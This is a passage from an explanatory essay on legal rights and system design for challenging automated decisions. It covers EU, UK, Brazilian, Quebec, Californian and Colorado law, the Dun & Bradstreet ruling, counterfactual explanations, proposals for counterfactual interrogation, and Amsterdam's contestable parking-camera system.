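It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act originally applied both Article 86 and most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. EU legislators then agreed to delay the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, and the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The delay postpones the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A claimant can argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, but the company can reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Relying on Article 86 before December 2027 is therefore risky.

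### Review of solely automated decisions

The UK, Brazil and Quebec all keep the GDPR's requirement that software alone made the decision, but differ on what follows.

The UK's 2025 act replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They allow software to take significant decisions using ordinary personal data by default, rather than only under the EU's three exceptions, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. They apply generally to significant decisions that are solely automated, including those that a statute authorises, so the British right to contest is wider in this respect than the EU's Article 22(3). The act contains no test for when a challenge should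 succeed. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Brazil's law lets a person request a review of any solely automated decision that affects their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. The 2018 text required a natural person to carry out the review. An amendment removed the requirement before the law took effect, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore a version of it. A Brazilian bank can therefore argue that running a loan application through software a second time counts as a review. That may be enough if someone has corrected a data-entry error, but software given the same inputs will usually produce the same result, and it cannot consider an argument that the inputs leave something out. The bank must explain its criteria and procedures on request, subject to commercial secrecy. If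 it withholds them on that ground, the data-protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

Quebec has the lowest threshold. Section 12.1 covers every decision that a business bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information, even if the effects are not serious. The business must disclose the automation no later than when it communicates the decision. On request, it must also give the personal information used and the reasons and principal factors behind the outcome. The person can put their case to an employee "in a position to review the decision". The section does not expressly require the employee to review it, but a business that gives people no chance to be heard risks a financial penalty. The section might even cover the traveller whose assistant cancelled her flight, because she would not need to show a legal or similarly significant effect. She would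 still have to persuade a regulator that the assistant's developer had made a decision about her.

These three laws share Article 22's weakness: an organisation can take a decision outside them by involving a person.

### A human before the decision takes effect

The EU's Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software only supports. It applies to people who work through digital platforms, whether employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation, a competent contact person to discuss it with, and a written statement of reasons no later than the day a suspension or termination takes effect.

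The worker, or in some cases a representative, can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or switching it off, so one worker's complaint can lead to a fix for the whole system. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this is a rule with some substantive content.

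A directive binds governments, and a worker can't normally enforce it against a private company until national law has put it into effect. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass that law, so a worker first has to check whether their own country has done so.

California also requires human involvement before the decision, but gives the worker much less recourse afterwards. Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work product and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the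 decision.

The employee then gets a written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human checked it. The notice names a contact. The employee can request a description of their own data but has no right to another review. If the check was careless, the employee must persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act, because legislators removed workers' right to sue under the act while the bill was still in the Senate.

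The penalty is $500 per violation, but some of the other enforcement provisions are stronger. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, which could keep a person in their job.

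SB 947 replaced a bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. According to *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the main concession was dropping a requirement that employers notify workers in advance of the systems used to make decisions about them. Under SB 947, an employee may first hear of the software on the day of dismissal.

A separate set of California privacy regulations takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that larger businesses must generally let people either opt out of significant automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. The rules apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a decision if a human reviewer understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. California therefore gives an appeal after the decision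 mainly to people whose case no human properly considered, and a check before the decision to employees whose employer relied on software.

### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's act treats partly automated decisions most systematically. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document*, 2026). It replaced a 2024 law that imposed duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination but never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the 2024 law, and a federal court stayed enforcement of that law in April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the new act dropped the anti-discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit. Colorado has therefore kept an individual right but given up much of the system-wide regulation that Kaminski and Urban wanted alongside it.

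Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the right arises when software "materially influences" a decision with an adverse outcome in a listed field, such as lending, housing, education or employment. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the person. The bank's refusal of Aisha's application could qualify even though an employee had looked at her file. The bank would have to tell her within 30 days what part the software played. She could then ask it to correct factual errors and request a human review. Scores and predictions are exempt from correction, so she could have the bank fix her debt figure but not her score. A reviewer could, however, disregard the score.

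Aisha would find it hard to prove that the score affected the decision, because the bank holds the evidence. The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October 2026 address this problem by presuming that an output affected the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information.

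Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer who reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds falls within it. He is right about that, and the act does require an effect on the outcome. But the presumption only decides who must produce the evidence, and the bank is the one that knows what its loan officer read. A bank with decent records should be able to rebut the presumption, provided the final rules give those records real weight.

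The act also defines meaningful review more fully than most of the other laws. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. However, an organisation must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the requirement.

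The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August, tried to limit when an organisation could refuse a review as not commercially reasonable. The organisation would have to prove this with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, the rules would presume that a review was commercially reasonable. The organisation would have 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review, and would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. The rules would bar software from assisting the reviewer.

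Two examples in the August draft show how a review's purpose affects what the reviewer examines. In one, a property company's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations, but it has no record that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. The software worked as designed on incomplete data, so checking it would achieve nothing, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This second review, by the definitions of Freiesleben and colleagues, tests only whether the shop followed its own rule, so it can't identify a customer who would have paid her bills despite a low score.

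The August text has since been revised. Crenshaw complains that the October version of the human-review rule still demands more than the act does, and he wants at least a year before the duties apply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and companies should check the deadlines above against those final rules.

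Enforcement may be the larger problem. Only the attorney general can enforce the new rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting, provided that it can be fixed and was not knowing or repeated. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post. An applicant whose bank ignores her request can complain, but the act gives her no right to sue.

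### Correcting the data and leaving the decision alone

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets detailed rules for a narrow purpose. When a person disputes an item in their credit file, the credit bureau must carry out a "reinvestigation", normally within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person supplies more information during that time. Within five business days, the bureau must notify whoever provided the item. It must correct or delete the item if it proves inaccurate or incomplete or can't be verified, so the person doesn't have to prove it false. Similarly, under Colorado's August draft, a person's word that data is wrong is enough if the organisation got the data from another source and has no documents to support it.

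The US act also lets individuals sue over many violations, with statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful ones, plus punitive damages and legal fees. This gives them considerably more leverage than applicants have under Colorado's new act.

But the procedure only corrects the credit file. Suppose Aisha's bank refused her mortgage because a bureau still listed a loan she had paid off. The bureau must delete the loan and, if she asks, tell recent recipients of her report. The bank doesn't have to reopen her application, and the house may have been sold by the time she reapplies. Under Colorado's August draft, she could ask the bank to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result. The federal act also doesn't help an applicant whose data were accurate but whom the lender misjudged.

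### The driver in Europe and in Colorado

Suppose the deactivated driver works in an EU country that has put the Platform Work Directive into national law. If the fraud software closed his account by itself, the company has broken the rule that a human must make that decision. If an employee closed it on the software's recommendation, Article 11 still applies, because the software supported the decision. The company must give him written reasons by the day of the closure. If the company cites three trips with suspicious detours, he can respond that a road was shut that night, and the company then has two weeks to send a reasoned reply.

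The driver is less certain to get his account back. The duty to correct applies when a decision infringes his rights, and the directive leaves most of those rights to other law. He has a strong claim if the closure broke his contract or national rules on dismissal. But if his contract lets the company end the arrangement on short notice without cause, he may have trouble showing an infringement even if he wins the argument about the detours. Article 11 also excludes some platform workers because they count as "business users" under an older EU regulation with its own complaint procedure. This exclusion probably doesn't apply to ride-hailing drivers, since the Court of Justice has treated Uber as a transport company.

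If the same driver works in Denver, his challenge under the 2026 act is likely to fail before anyone looks at the trips. The act covers work only where it creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and ride-hailing companies usually engage drivers as contractors. Even if he proved he was an employee, the company would point to the act's exclusion for activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The exclusion goes on to mention controls "required under state or federal law", so he could argue that it covers only fraud checks that some law demands. But he has no income and would probably need a lawyer to make that argument, so he would do better to start with a separate 2024 Colorado statute that regulates deactivation by ride-hailing companies.

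SB 947 would probably not help him in California either. Earlier versions protected "workers" and mentioned deactivation, but the final act refers to employees and to discipline or termination, with one reference to a "deactivation decision" left in the enforcement section. State law treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors. The California privacy regulations do cover contractors, so he would look there for an opt-out or an appeal.

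Colorado's act works better for a warehouse employee who loses her job because of a productivity score. Her work is in a covered field, nobody suspects her of fraud, and the software need only have materially influenced the dismissal. But her employer could take 30 days to send the disclosure and, under the August draft, another 45 to complete the review. She could therefore wait 75 days for an answer, without wages unless the employer suspends the dismissal, while the European driver should have one within two weeks of asking.

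## Giving people reasons and evidence they can argue with

A right to a review is of little use to someone who has no arguments or evidence to give the reviewer. The main EU ruling on what a company must tell people about an automated decision arose from a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a woman, called "CK" in the court papers, after the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated credit assessment of her. The data the agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, according to *ECJ*, a report on the German technology news site heise, so the refusal made no sense to her. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK asked the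 Vienna administrative court to enforce the finding, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to tell her.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a press release on the judgment). A general account of how credit scoring works would therefore not be enough for CK, who needs to know why good data led to a bad result.

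The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough either. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Few people could tell from a formula whether their income or an old address had led to their rejection. The Court said only that it "could" be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, so a controller may explain the decision in another way.

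Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a trade secret. Datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies this provision as section 4(6) of the Austrian data-protection act. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A controller that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A credit agency can no longer refuse to disclose its weights just by calling them a trade secret, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

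The person may still get less than she asked for and may wait a long time. The CJEU's full judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) records that the Vienna court decided to refer its questions in February 2022, three years before the CJEU answered them. Within two weeks of the ruling, the Austrian data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial-services trade association about it.

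### One explanation, three possible mistakes

The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the result would have changed if some of the person's data had been different. Organisations like these explanations because they are cheap to produce, easy to understand and don't require access to the software's inner workings.

A small credit model shows what they leave out. Suppose Aisha's bank calculates a score as follows:

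score = 2 × annual income (in thousands of euros) − 4 × monthly debt payments (in hundreds of euros) − 8 if many borrowers in her postcode have defaulted

The bank lends if the score is at least 60. Aisha earns €43,000, the bank's records show debt payments of €600 a month, and her postcode triggers the deduction. Her score is 86 − 24 − 8 = 54, and the bank refuses her. An extra €3,000 of income would add the missing six points, so the bank writes: "Had your income been €3,000 higher, we would have approved your loan."

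Now suppose that the bank has made one of these mistakes:

| Mistake | Score without the mistake | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: she pays only €400 a month, because she has paid off a car loan | 86 − 16 − 8 = 62 | The figure on record for her debt payments |
| Model: past loans justify deducting 2 points per €100 of debt payments, not 4 | 86 − 12 − 8 = 66 | Evidence of how borrowers with similar debts repaid |
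| Rule: the bank has no good reason to count her postcode | 86 − 24 = 62 | The deduction itself, and the bank's reason for it |

In all three cases the bank should have lent to her, and its sentence about her income is true. The sentence gives her recourse, since she could look for a better-paid job, but she can't tell from it that anything went wrong.

A different counterfactual might have helped. If the bank had told her it would approve her with debt payments of €450 or less, she would have noticed that she already pays less. A counterfactual about her postcode would have revealed the deduction. But no counterfactual that the bank calculates from its own formula can show that the 4 should be a 2, because the bank uses the 4 in every such calculation.

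### Who chooses the counterfactual

The bank in this example may have picked the income counterfactual innocently, but Huang and Grote worry about organisations that pick one to protect themselves. They imagine Kenji, a job applicant whom an employer's model would have accepted either if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. If the extra year counts as the smaller change, an employer that reports only the smallest change will tell him about that and not about race. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on either change, because there is no neutral way to measure which is smaller.

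Finding such evidence takes many tests. A model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who wants to rule out discrimination must therefore test combinations of changes as well as single ones. Two yes-or-no characteristics require 3 tests, and ten require 1,023.

People also need background knowledge to see what a counterfactual means. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%, provided he knows enough medicine to see how his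 disorder bears on the prediction.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the software several what-if questions of their own, with help from a case worker. They compare the case worker to a doctor, who knows what to ask a patient with an unexplained headache.

How much the answers must prove depends on what the person wants. Huang and Grote's definition of contestability requires only enough evidence to start a review, and they distinguish this from a stricter standard for overturning the decision. They use no symbols, but one could write the difference roughly as follows, where e is the evidence and r is lower than v:

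- start a review if P(decision wrong | e) > r;
- overturn the decision if P(decision wrong | e) > v.

They leave the level of proof to the law or practice of each field.

### When the evidence shows that this decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues are interested in the stricter standard. As before, y is 1 if Aisha would repay, p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with her features x, and τ is the bank's threshold. Write x̃ for her features as the bank has recorded them and p̂ for the model's estimate. The decision that the bank's own rule requires is d(x), which is 1 (lend) if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise. The actual decision is d̂(x̃), which is 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise. They then define four terms, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

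| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ y | The bank refused someone who would repay, or lent to someone who would not |
| Epistemically contestable | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | The bank broke its own rule, given her true figures |
| Somewhere contestable | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z within a distance ε of x̃ | The bank would break its rule for her or for someone with similar figures |
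| Somewhere inaccurate | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z within ε of x̃ | The model's estimate is off for her or for someone similar, even if the decision is right |

Their main negative result is that common explanation methods reach only the bottom two rows. They show this by pairing each method with an expectation most people share. Counterfactuals can conflict with the expectation that near-identical applicants get the same answer. A method called LIME estimates whether each feature pushes the result up or down for people like the applicant, and the direction may be the opposite of what she expects. "Anchors" are conditions that almost settle the result by themselves, and she may think they shouldn't.

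One of their examples uses a public set of 1,000 German loan records. They trained a decision tree that refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved him if he had asked for 1,382, even though asking for more money shouldn't make a loan safer. They had deliberately let the tree overfit, and it was right about only 68% of the test cases, while approving everybody would have been right about 70%. The example shows that such oddities can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur in a bank's software.

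Even a real inconsistency in a model's decisions may not help the person who finds it. Consider a slightly altered version of one of their counterexamples, in which the bank's threshold for approving a loan is a 50% chance of repayment. An applicant has a 20% chance of repaying, the model estimates 40%, and the bank rightly refuses her. She discovers that the bank would approve a very similar applicant, whose true chance is 26% but whose estimated chance is 52%. The bank has been inconsistent, but its mistake was to approve the other applicant. Her discovery might justify a review of the model without giving her a claim to the loan.

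Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that go further.

Incorrect data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a decision. If Aisha proves that her true figures are x, and the model would decide differently on them than on the recorded figures x̃, so that d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃), then the decision is epistemically contestable as long as the model is otherwise correct. The bank could defend the decision only by questioning its own model. To make this challenge, Aisha needs to see the recorded figures and test the corrected ones, as she could with the €400 of debt payments that raise her score to 62.

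A second kind of evidence comes from disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 of them would approve Aisha. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the bound is

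θ = min(share of models that approve, share that refuse).

Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a ground for reversal, but it fits the lower standard for starting a review much better. θ is the smaller of two shares, so it can never exceed a half and cannot alone show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Aisha would have a stronger case if 70 of the models approved her and the bank used one of the other 30, but she would then be relying on the majority of models rather than on the theorem's bound.

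The third kind is evidence that the software never used. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and the essay's version history. Extra facts E overrule a decision based on X if d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e), that is, if applying the same threshold to all the evidence gives a different answer. The school or bank is unlikely to have a model that includes handwritten notes, so in practice the person has to explain why the new facts matter, and the two sides negotiate.

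Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that deciding on more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof counts bad loans and wrong refusals equally, which suits a threshold of 0.5 but not Aisha's 0.90. Suppose everyone in a group has a 91% chance of repaying. The bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 9% of them. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 95% and 87%, and the bank refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid. It makes fewer bad loans but more mistakes in total. Considering all the evidence still makes sense for a bank that particularly wants to avoid bad loans, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

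Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. The right to express a point of view would cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation could cover what-if questions and disagreement between models. *Dun & Bradstreet* gives this argument some support. But the Court mentioned altered data only as one possible way to explain a decision, and did not say the person may choose which alterations to test.

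### Counterfactual interrogation

Stewart would create that right expressly. Of the five kinds of failure he lists, his proposal concerns reasons without evidence. "Counterfactual interrogation" would let a person change the inputs to the software and see what happens, without a lawsuit:

1. After an adverse decision in which software played a material part, the person has 30 days to ask for access.
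2. She gets a test version of the same model that assessed her, and can make up to 50 queries. A standard set, using 10 to 15 of them, checks for effects of race, sex, age and disability.
3. For each query she sees the score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but not the model's inner workings.
4. If a change that shouldn't matter turns a refusal into an acceptance, or moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points, she has grounds for appeal. Smaller shifts count if she was near the threshold or if at least three tests fit a known pattern of discrimination.
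5. The organisation must then justify the difference. If it has not kept the original model, the presumption is in her favour.

Stewart illustrates this with Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system scores at 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, which is strong evidence that the system penalises her age. When she instead replaces two older technologies on her CV with newer ones, it rises to 0.69, but the employer can easily reply that the technologies are different skills. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes should be irrelevant, and leaves the question to whoever decides the appeal.

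Nobody has yet tried the procedure. Stewart's evidence comes from 168 legal cases between 2012 and 2025, 120 of them concluded, on subjects including hiring, housing and criminal justice. Among the concluded cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence of how the software behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they had none. Another of his tables lists 13 cases without evidence, but the contrast is just as sharp. In one successful case, a US agency could show from a company's hiring results that the company's software rejected older applicants. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, could not check how a risk-assessment tool had weighed the facts about him, and the state's supreme court upheld its use in his sentencing.

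Stewart also checked whether good explanations made a difference. Among people who had evidence, 94% succeeded both where the organisation had explained itself in detail and where it had explained nothing. The four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

These figures don't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and companies settle when the evidence looks bad, as Stewart acknowledges. He coded all the cases himself. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access to evidence if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the software, so a strong case was more likely to count as one with evidence. The finding about explanations covers only people who had already gone to a court or regulator. A clear explanation may matter most earlier, when someone is deciding whether to complain.

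Plaintiffs can have evidence about an algorithm and still lose. Stewart counts six such cases against online platforms and attributes all six losses to section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. But the US Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), because they had not stated a valid claim that the company aided terrorism, and it declined to address section 230 in another, *Gonzalez v. Google*.

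### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Stewart argues that people could test the software without learning how to fool it, because 50 queries are enough to find out whether a model reacts to age but far too few to map a system with dozens of inputs. He points out that campaigners have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 to test for discrimination, without the gaming that critics feared. His proposed limits need revising, since he also suggests a cap of 10 queries a month across all applications, which would stop most people from using their 50 within the 30 days.

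Fraud detection is harder, because fraudsters want to learn what triggers an alarm. Stewart would not let people query such systems themselves. The driver whose account was closed by fraud software would have to go through a licensed representative, who could examine the system and give him a summary, possibly after a delay. That profession doesn't exist yet, and the driver would lose income during any delay.

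Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators, with penalties for treating test queries differently.

On secrecy, he argues that people would see only outputs. Huang and Grote are more cautious, because researchers have shown that someone with enough outputs can reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Limiting queries reduces this risk but also makes an honest person less likely to find the evidence she needs. Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, an authority or court can still look at what the company won't show her.

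Stewart estimates that testing facilities would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. He bases this on the cost of GDPR access requests and of credit-report disputes. Americans file about 8 million of these disputes a year, roughly one for every 25 people with active credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. The comparison is rough, because checking an item in a credit file is simpler than keeping an old model running and judging whether it treated someone unfairly. Case workers and additional models would cost more. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that an organisation that can't afford to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is tolerable.

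### What European experts advised

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues asked 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions how explanations help people contest decisions. Some had helped to draft the EU's AI ethics guidelines or worked on the AI Act. The researchers withheld each expert's role so that the experts could speak freely, so readers can't tell which views came from regulators and which from academics.

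In interviews of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They then discussed a system that France's family-benefits agency uses to predict which recipients have received money they weren't entitled to. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation.

Many of them thought people needed an explanation before they could contest a decision. Schmude and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation they had in mind descriptive and normative. A descriptive explanation covers how the software reached its result, and a normative one covers why the agency is entitled to decide that way and who is responsible. Aisha could use a descriptive explanation to find the wrong debt figure, but she would need a normative one to challenge the postcode deduction.

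The experts also advised a fictional benefit recipient whom the system had flagged. One thought she "doesn't stand a chance", because the agency had chosen indicators that counted against people like her and she could hardly change them. If the agency applied its rules correctly, an individual complaint might fail even with good evidence. Several experts preferred to challenge the pattern of decisions through collective action, such as a class action or a campaign by a civil-society group. A notice can support such a challenge by disclosing the rule and the reason for it as well as the recipient's own data.

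One expert who was asked to advise the agency warned that if the agency explained itself properly, it would be "submerged by requests and contestation". The study has no figures on this, and credit-report disputes suggest that most people don't complain. The experts also knew much more about court remedies than about informal ones such as mediation, which may partly explain why regulation covers informal remedies so little.

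### What a usable notice contains

Where *Dun & Bradstreet* applies, the person is entitled to know which of her data the controller used and how that data led to the result. Most of the other items below go beyond what the Court required, but each gives her something to check or dispute. The main reasons should fit on the first page, with the details on later pages, because a long technical document can also fail the Court's test.

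An AI assistant could send the traveller something much shorter: her request, the interpretation it acted on, what it cancelled and at what cost, and whether she can still reverse it. For Aisha's loan, a full notice might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision and the part software played | We refused your loan on 3 March. Software calculated your score, and no employee reviewed it. |
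| The data, with sources and dates | Income €43,000 (your February payslip); debt payments €600 a month (credit bureau, last September); your postcode. |
| How the data led to the result | You scored 54 and needed 60. We deducted 24 points for debt payments and 8 for your postcode. |
| The reason for the rule | Why we set the threshold at 60, and why we count postcodes. |
| Changes that would alter the result | Debt payments of €450 or less, an income of €46,000, or a postcode without the deduction. You can test other changes online. |
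| How uncertain the result is | Of 100 equally accurate models, 30 would have approved you. |
| What we have withheld | The method for rating postcodes, as a trade secret. The data-protection authority can examine it. |
| What would change our decision | Proof that a figure is wrong, or facts the score ignores, such as your savings. |
| How to contest | A named contact, the deadline, the date by which we will reply, where to get free help, and where to complain if you disagree with our reply. |

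## Designing a system so that its decisions can be challenged

Aisha's bank can send her a notice like that only if it recorded where each figure came from and kept the model that produced her score. It can't recover missing records or a discarded model after she complains. A system is contestable by design if the organisation builds in the means to challenge its decisions before any dispute arises. These include records, controls for staff, a channel for complaints and people with time to answer them.

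In Amsterdam, cars with cameras drive through the city and read number plates, and software checks a national register to see whether each parked car has paid. According to *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), it became clear only after the cars were in use that some drivers deserved an exemption, for example because they were unloading. The city then added a human check before each fine and a website where drivers could see the photos and object.

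### The legal argument

In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada argues for contestability by design, starting from two weaknesses in the GDPR's right to human intervention. It is unclear which decisions the right covers, and people who have the right may be unable to use it well because they lack information or the human who intervenes is biased. In a passage that Lyons and colleagues quote, he argues that users and third parties should at minimum be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision".

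Sarra (2020) argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that human intervention is not enough to make a decision contestable. For example, an employee reviewing a driver's automated fine could check that the software worked properly and confirm the fine without hearing from the driver. Sarra takes his stricter meaning of "contest" from Roman law, where *litis contestatio* was the moment at which two parties called witnesses and fixed in public exactly what they disagreed about, before a procedure that led to a judgment. He infers that Article 22 gives people the right to be heard, to present evidence and to receive a decision from someone equally distant from both sides. The organisation has to provide for this exchange internally, through a process that is quicker and less formal than a court's.

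On this account, what an explanation has to contain also depends on the objection. A driver who says he was unloading needs the photos, while one who thinks the city shouldn't fine parents for stopping outside a school needs the reason for the rule. Sarra therefore says an organisation cannot decide in advance what a sufficient explanation is.

Sarra also points out a problem with the wording of Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. Once an employee has reviewed a decision, the organisation can say that it is no longer solely automated and that the right to contest it has lapsed. If the person contests the decision without first asking for an employee to review it, the organisation might use software to handle the challenge, and the person would then have to contest that result too. Sarra proposes that the right should end only if the employee substantially changes the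 decision, not if they merely confirm it.

This would stop companies from ending the right to contest a decision by having an employee approve it without reviewing it, but it works badly for partial corrections. If an employee at the bank replaced the refusal with an offer of half the loan, Aisha could no longer contest the decision under Article 22. Article 22 also doesn't mention evidence or an impartial reviewer, so a company could deny that Sarra's reading is the law. A designer can still use Sarra's three rights as a specification.

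### Five features, applied to a parking fine

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turns arguments like these into a design framework. From a review of 19 papers, it extracts five features that make a system contestable and six practices for developing one. As described in *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), Amsterdam's parking system has at least part of each feature.

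Developers build in safeguards that limit what software can do by itself and that operate before a decision takes effect. In Amsterdam, for example, a driver has five minutes to pay after the camera car passes. In a stronger safeguard suggested in the framework, a second automated system outside the organisation checks the decisions and a person looks at any disagreement. If the city's software read the last character of a plate as an 8 and the other system read a B, an employee would look at the photo.

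Interactive controls are mainly for staff, who use them to correct or override the software. A parking inspector looks at four photos to check that the software read the plate correctly and that there are no exceptional circumstances, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, they send a colleague on a scooter. People subject to a decision can have such controls too. For instance, a courier might upload a delivery note before the inspector decides.

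Explanations are mostly for the person subject to the decision, after it has been made. To give one, an organisation must be able to trace and reproduce the decision, which means logging the inputs, the state of the model and the rules in force at the time. Amsterdam's website shows drivers the photos of their number plate and its surroundings, with bystanders made unrecognisable. Drivers can use these photos to dispute the facts. Under the framework, the organisation should also justify the decision, but Alfrink and colleagues found the city less interested in this, or less aware of it.

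The person subject to a decision, or someone acting for them, can also request intervention after it is made. Drivers have six weeks to appeal on the website, and a third-party service will object on their behalf free of charge. Under the framework, the two sides should also exchange arguments, and a successful challenge should lead to a new decision, a reversal or compensation. The framework also suggests publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment. A driver can make a stronger case if he sees that others won their appeals because of the same badly placed sign.

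Tools for scrutiny let outsiders examine the whole system at any time, even if they have no decision to dispute. They include performance figures, comparisons with human decision-makers, and documents showing how a policy goal was turned into technical requirements and then code. Amsterdam, for example, has a public register of its algorithms. For the camera cars, figures on misread plates and cancelled fines would be especially useful. Alfrink points out that parcel couriers and parents dropping off children may receive more unwarranted fines than other drivers because they often stop at the kerb.

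### Six practices for developers

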